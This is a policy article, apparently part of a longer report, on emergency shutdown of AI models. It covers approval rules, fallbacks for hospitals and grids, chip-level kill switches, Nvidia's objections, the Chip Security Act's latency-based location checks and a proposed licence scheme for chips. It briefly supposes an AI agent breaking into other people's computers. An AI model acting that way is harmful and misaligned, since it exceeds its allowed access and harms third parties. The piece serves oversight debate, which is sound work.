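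Access controls reduce the danger, but they also slow shutdowns. If two managers must approve every shutdown, a dishonest employee cannot easily cause one alone, but an honest engineer who needs one at three in the morning must first reach both managers. One sensible arrangement would let a single person stop a training run or a test, where a false alarm costs mainly money, and require a second approval to withdraw a model that hospitals use. Restarting should need more approvals than stopping. European rules for emergency stops are similar in that releasing the button must not restart the machine.

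### Hospitals and power grids

The usual reply to the worry that a sudden shutdown would harm hospitals or power grids is to start with a milder measure, such as throttling. This works best when the fault is limited. If a model gives dangerous answers about chemistry, the provider can block those answers while a hospital goes on using it to summarise records. It works badly when an agent is breaking into other people's computers, because throttling only slows the attack, and the delay may give it time to spread. In that case, milder measures can protect the hospital only if the provider can separate the hospital's copy of the model from the one causing the trouble.

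Backups are more dependable if they have been tested. A hospital has a simple backup if its staff can still read the original records. A grid operator could rely on a safe state of the kind the EU's AI Act envisages. A second AI model is riskier. If it comes from the same provider, one order might stop both models. If it comes from a rival, that company may not have enough computing power when thousands of customers switch to it at once.

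Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. He recommends that organisations list where they use AI, which providers each process relies on, and what data and systems are connected to it. Many businesses reach a model through several layers of other companies' software and may not know they depend on it. Provider drills would also help, because an announced ten-minute stop would show a hospital whether its fallback works before it is needed in an emergency.

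The risk to hospitals is a weak argument against having a shutdown capability at all, because a hospital would need the same backup if the model failed for ordinary reasons.

### Stopping the chips

A shutdown mechanism built into the hardware could in principle stop some of the copies that providers cannot reach, because large models need advanced chips no matter who holds the weights. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid "operating licence", Axios reports. Without a licence, neither a smuggler nor a company under a shutdown order could use them. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would also have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism.

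Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes built-in kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, it argued that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device with built-in access for officials, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also pointed out that its processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic lights. Nvidia accepts features such as remote wiping on a phone because they are optional and the user controls them.

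Much of this is persuasive against a secret switch in every processor, but less so against a publicly documented licence that applies only to data-centre AI chips and would not affect the scanners. The objection about user control is harder to answer, because a thief or smuggler would turn off an optional mechanism. A chip-level stop is therefore useful against them only if users cannot control it, which is the feature Nvidia objects to. Anyone who broke into the licensing system might then be able to stop a whole country's data centres, whereas a shutdown mechanism for a single hosted model carries no comparable risk.

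#### The Chip Security Act

Congress has come closer to requiring chips that report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies and location "pings" among the acceptable methods.

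A ping measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres of cable away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the method is accurate to about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

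The group also says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The 2025 text says only that nothing in the act requires the Commerce Secretary to demand a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause does not prohibit the Secretary from demanding one. The same text tells the Secretary to study improvements, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and to require any that the study identifies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes the bill as directing officials to assess mechanisms that could degrade a chip's performance or disable it. A future Secretary who wanted a kill switch could cite some of this text, though the clause about functionality would make the attempt contentious.

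The dispute over whether tracking is practical has narrowed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence that tracking is practical. The company announced that it would require certain foreign customers that rent out AI chips to adopt software that can track the chips' location for US government audits, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Nvidia thus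 made a form of tracking a contractual requirement before any statute did.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The final text of the package had not yet been released. If the act passes in the form that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose the requirement, according to Rehman.

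The act would reveal where chips are but would not shut them down. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. He described a similar idea to Reuters in 2025, saying that unlicensed chips should not start up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

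Even Foster's plan would control chips, not models. If a thief ran stolen weights on licensed machines in a rented data centre, the chips would work normally until someone discovered what they were running. Officials could then refuse to renew the licence, but that would also stop any other customer's work on the same chips. Officials might have no control at all over chips already sold without the mechanism. Investigators could at least use location records to find the right building, and for most purposes its owner can turn off the machines without a switch inside the chip.
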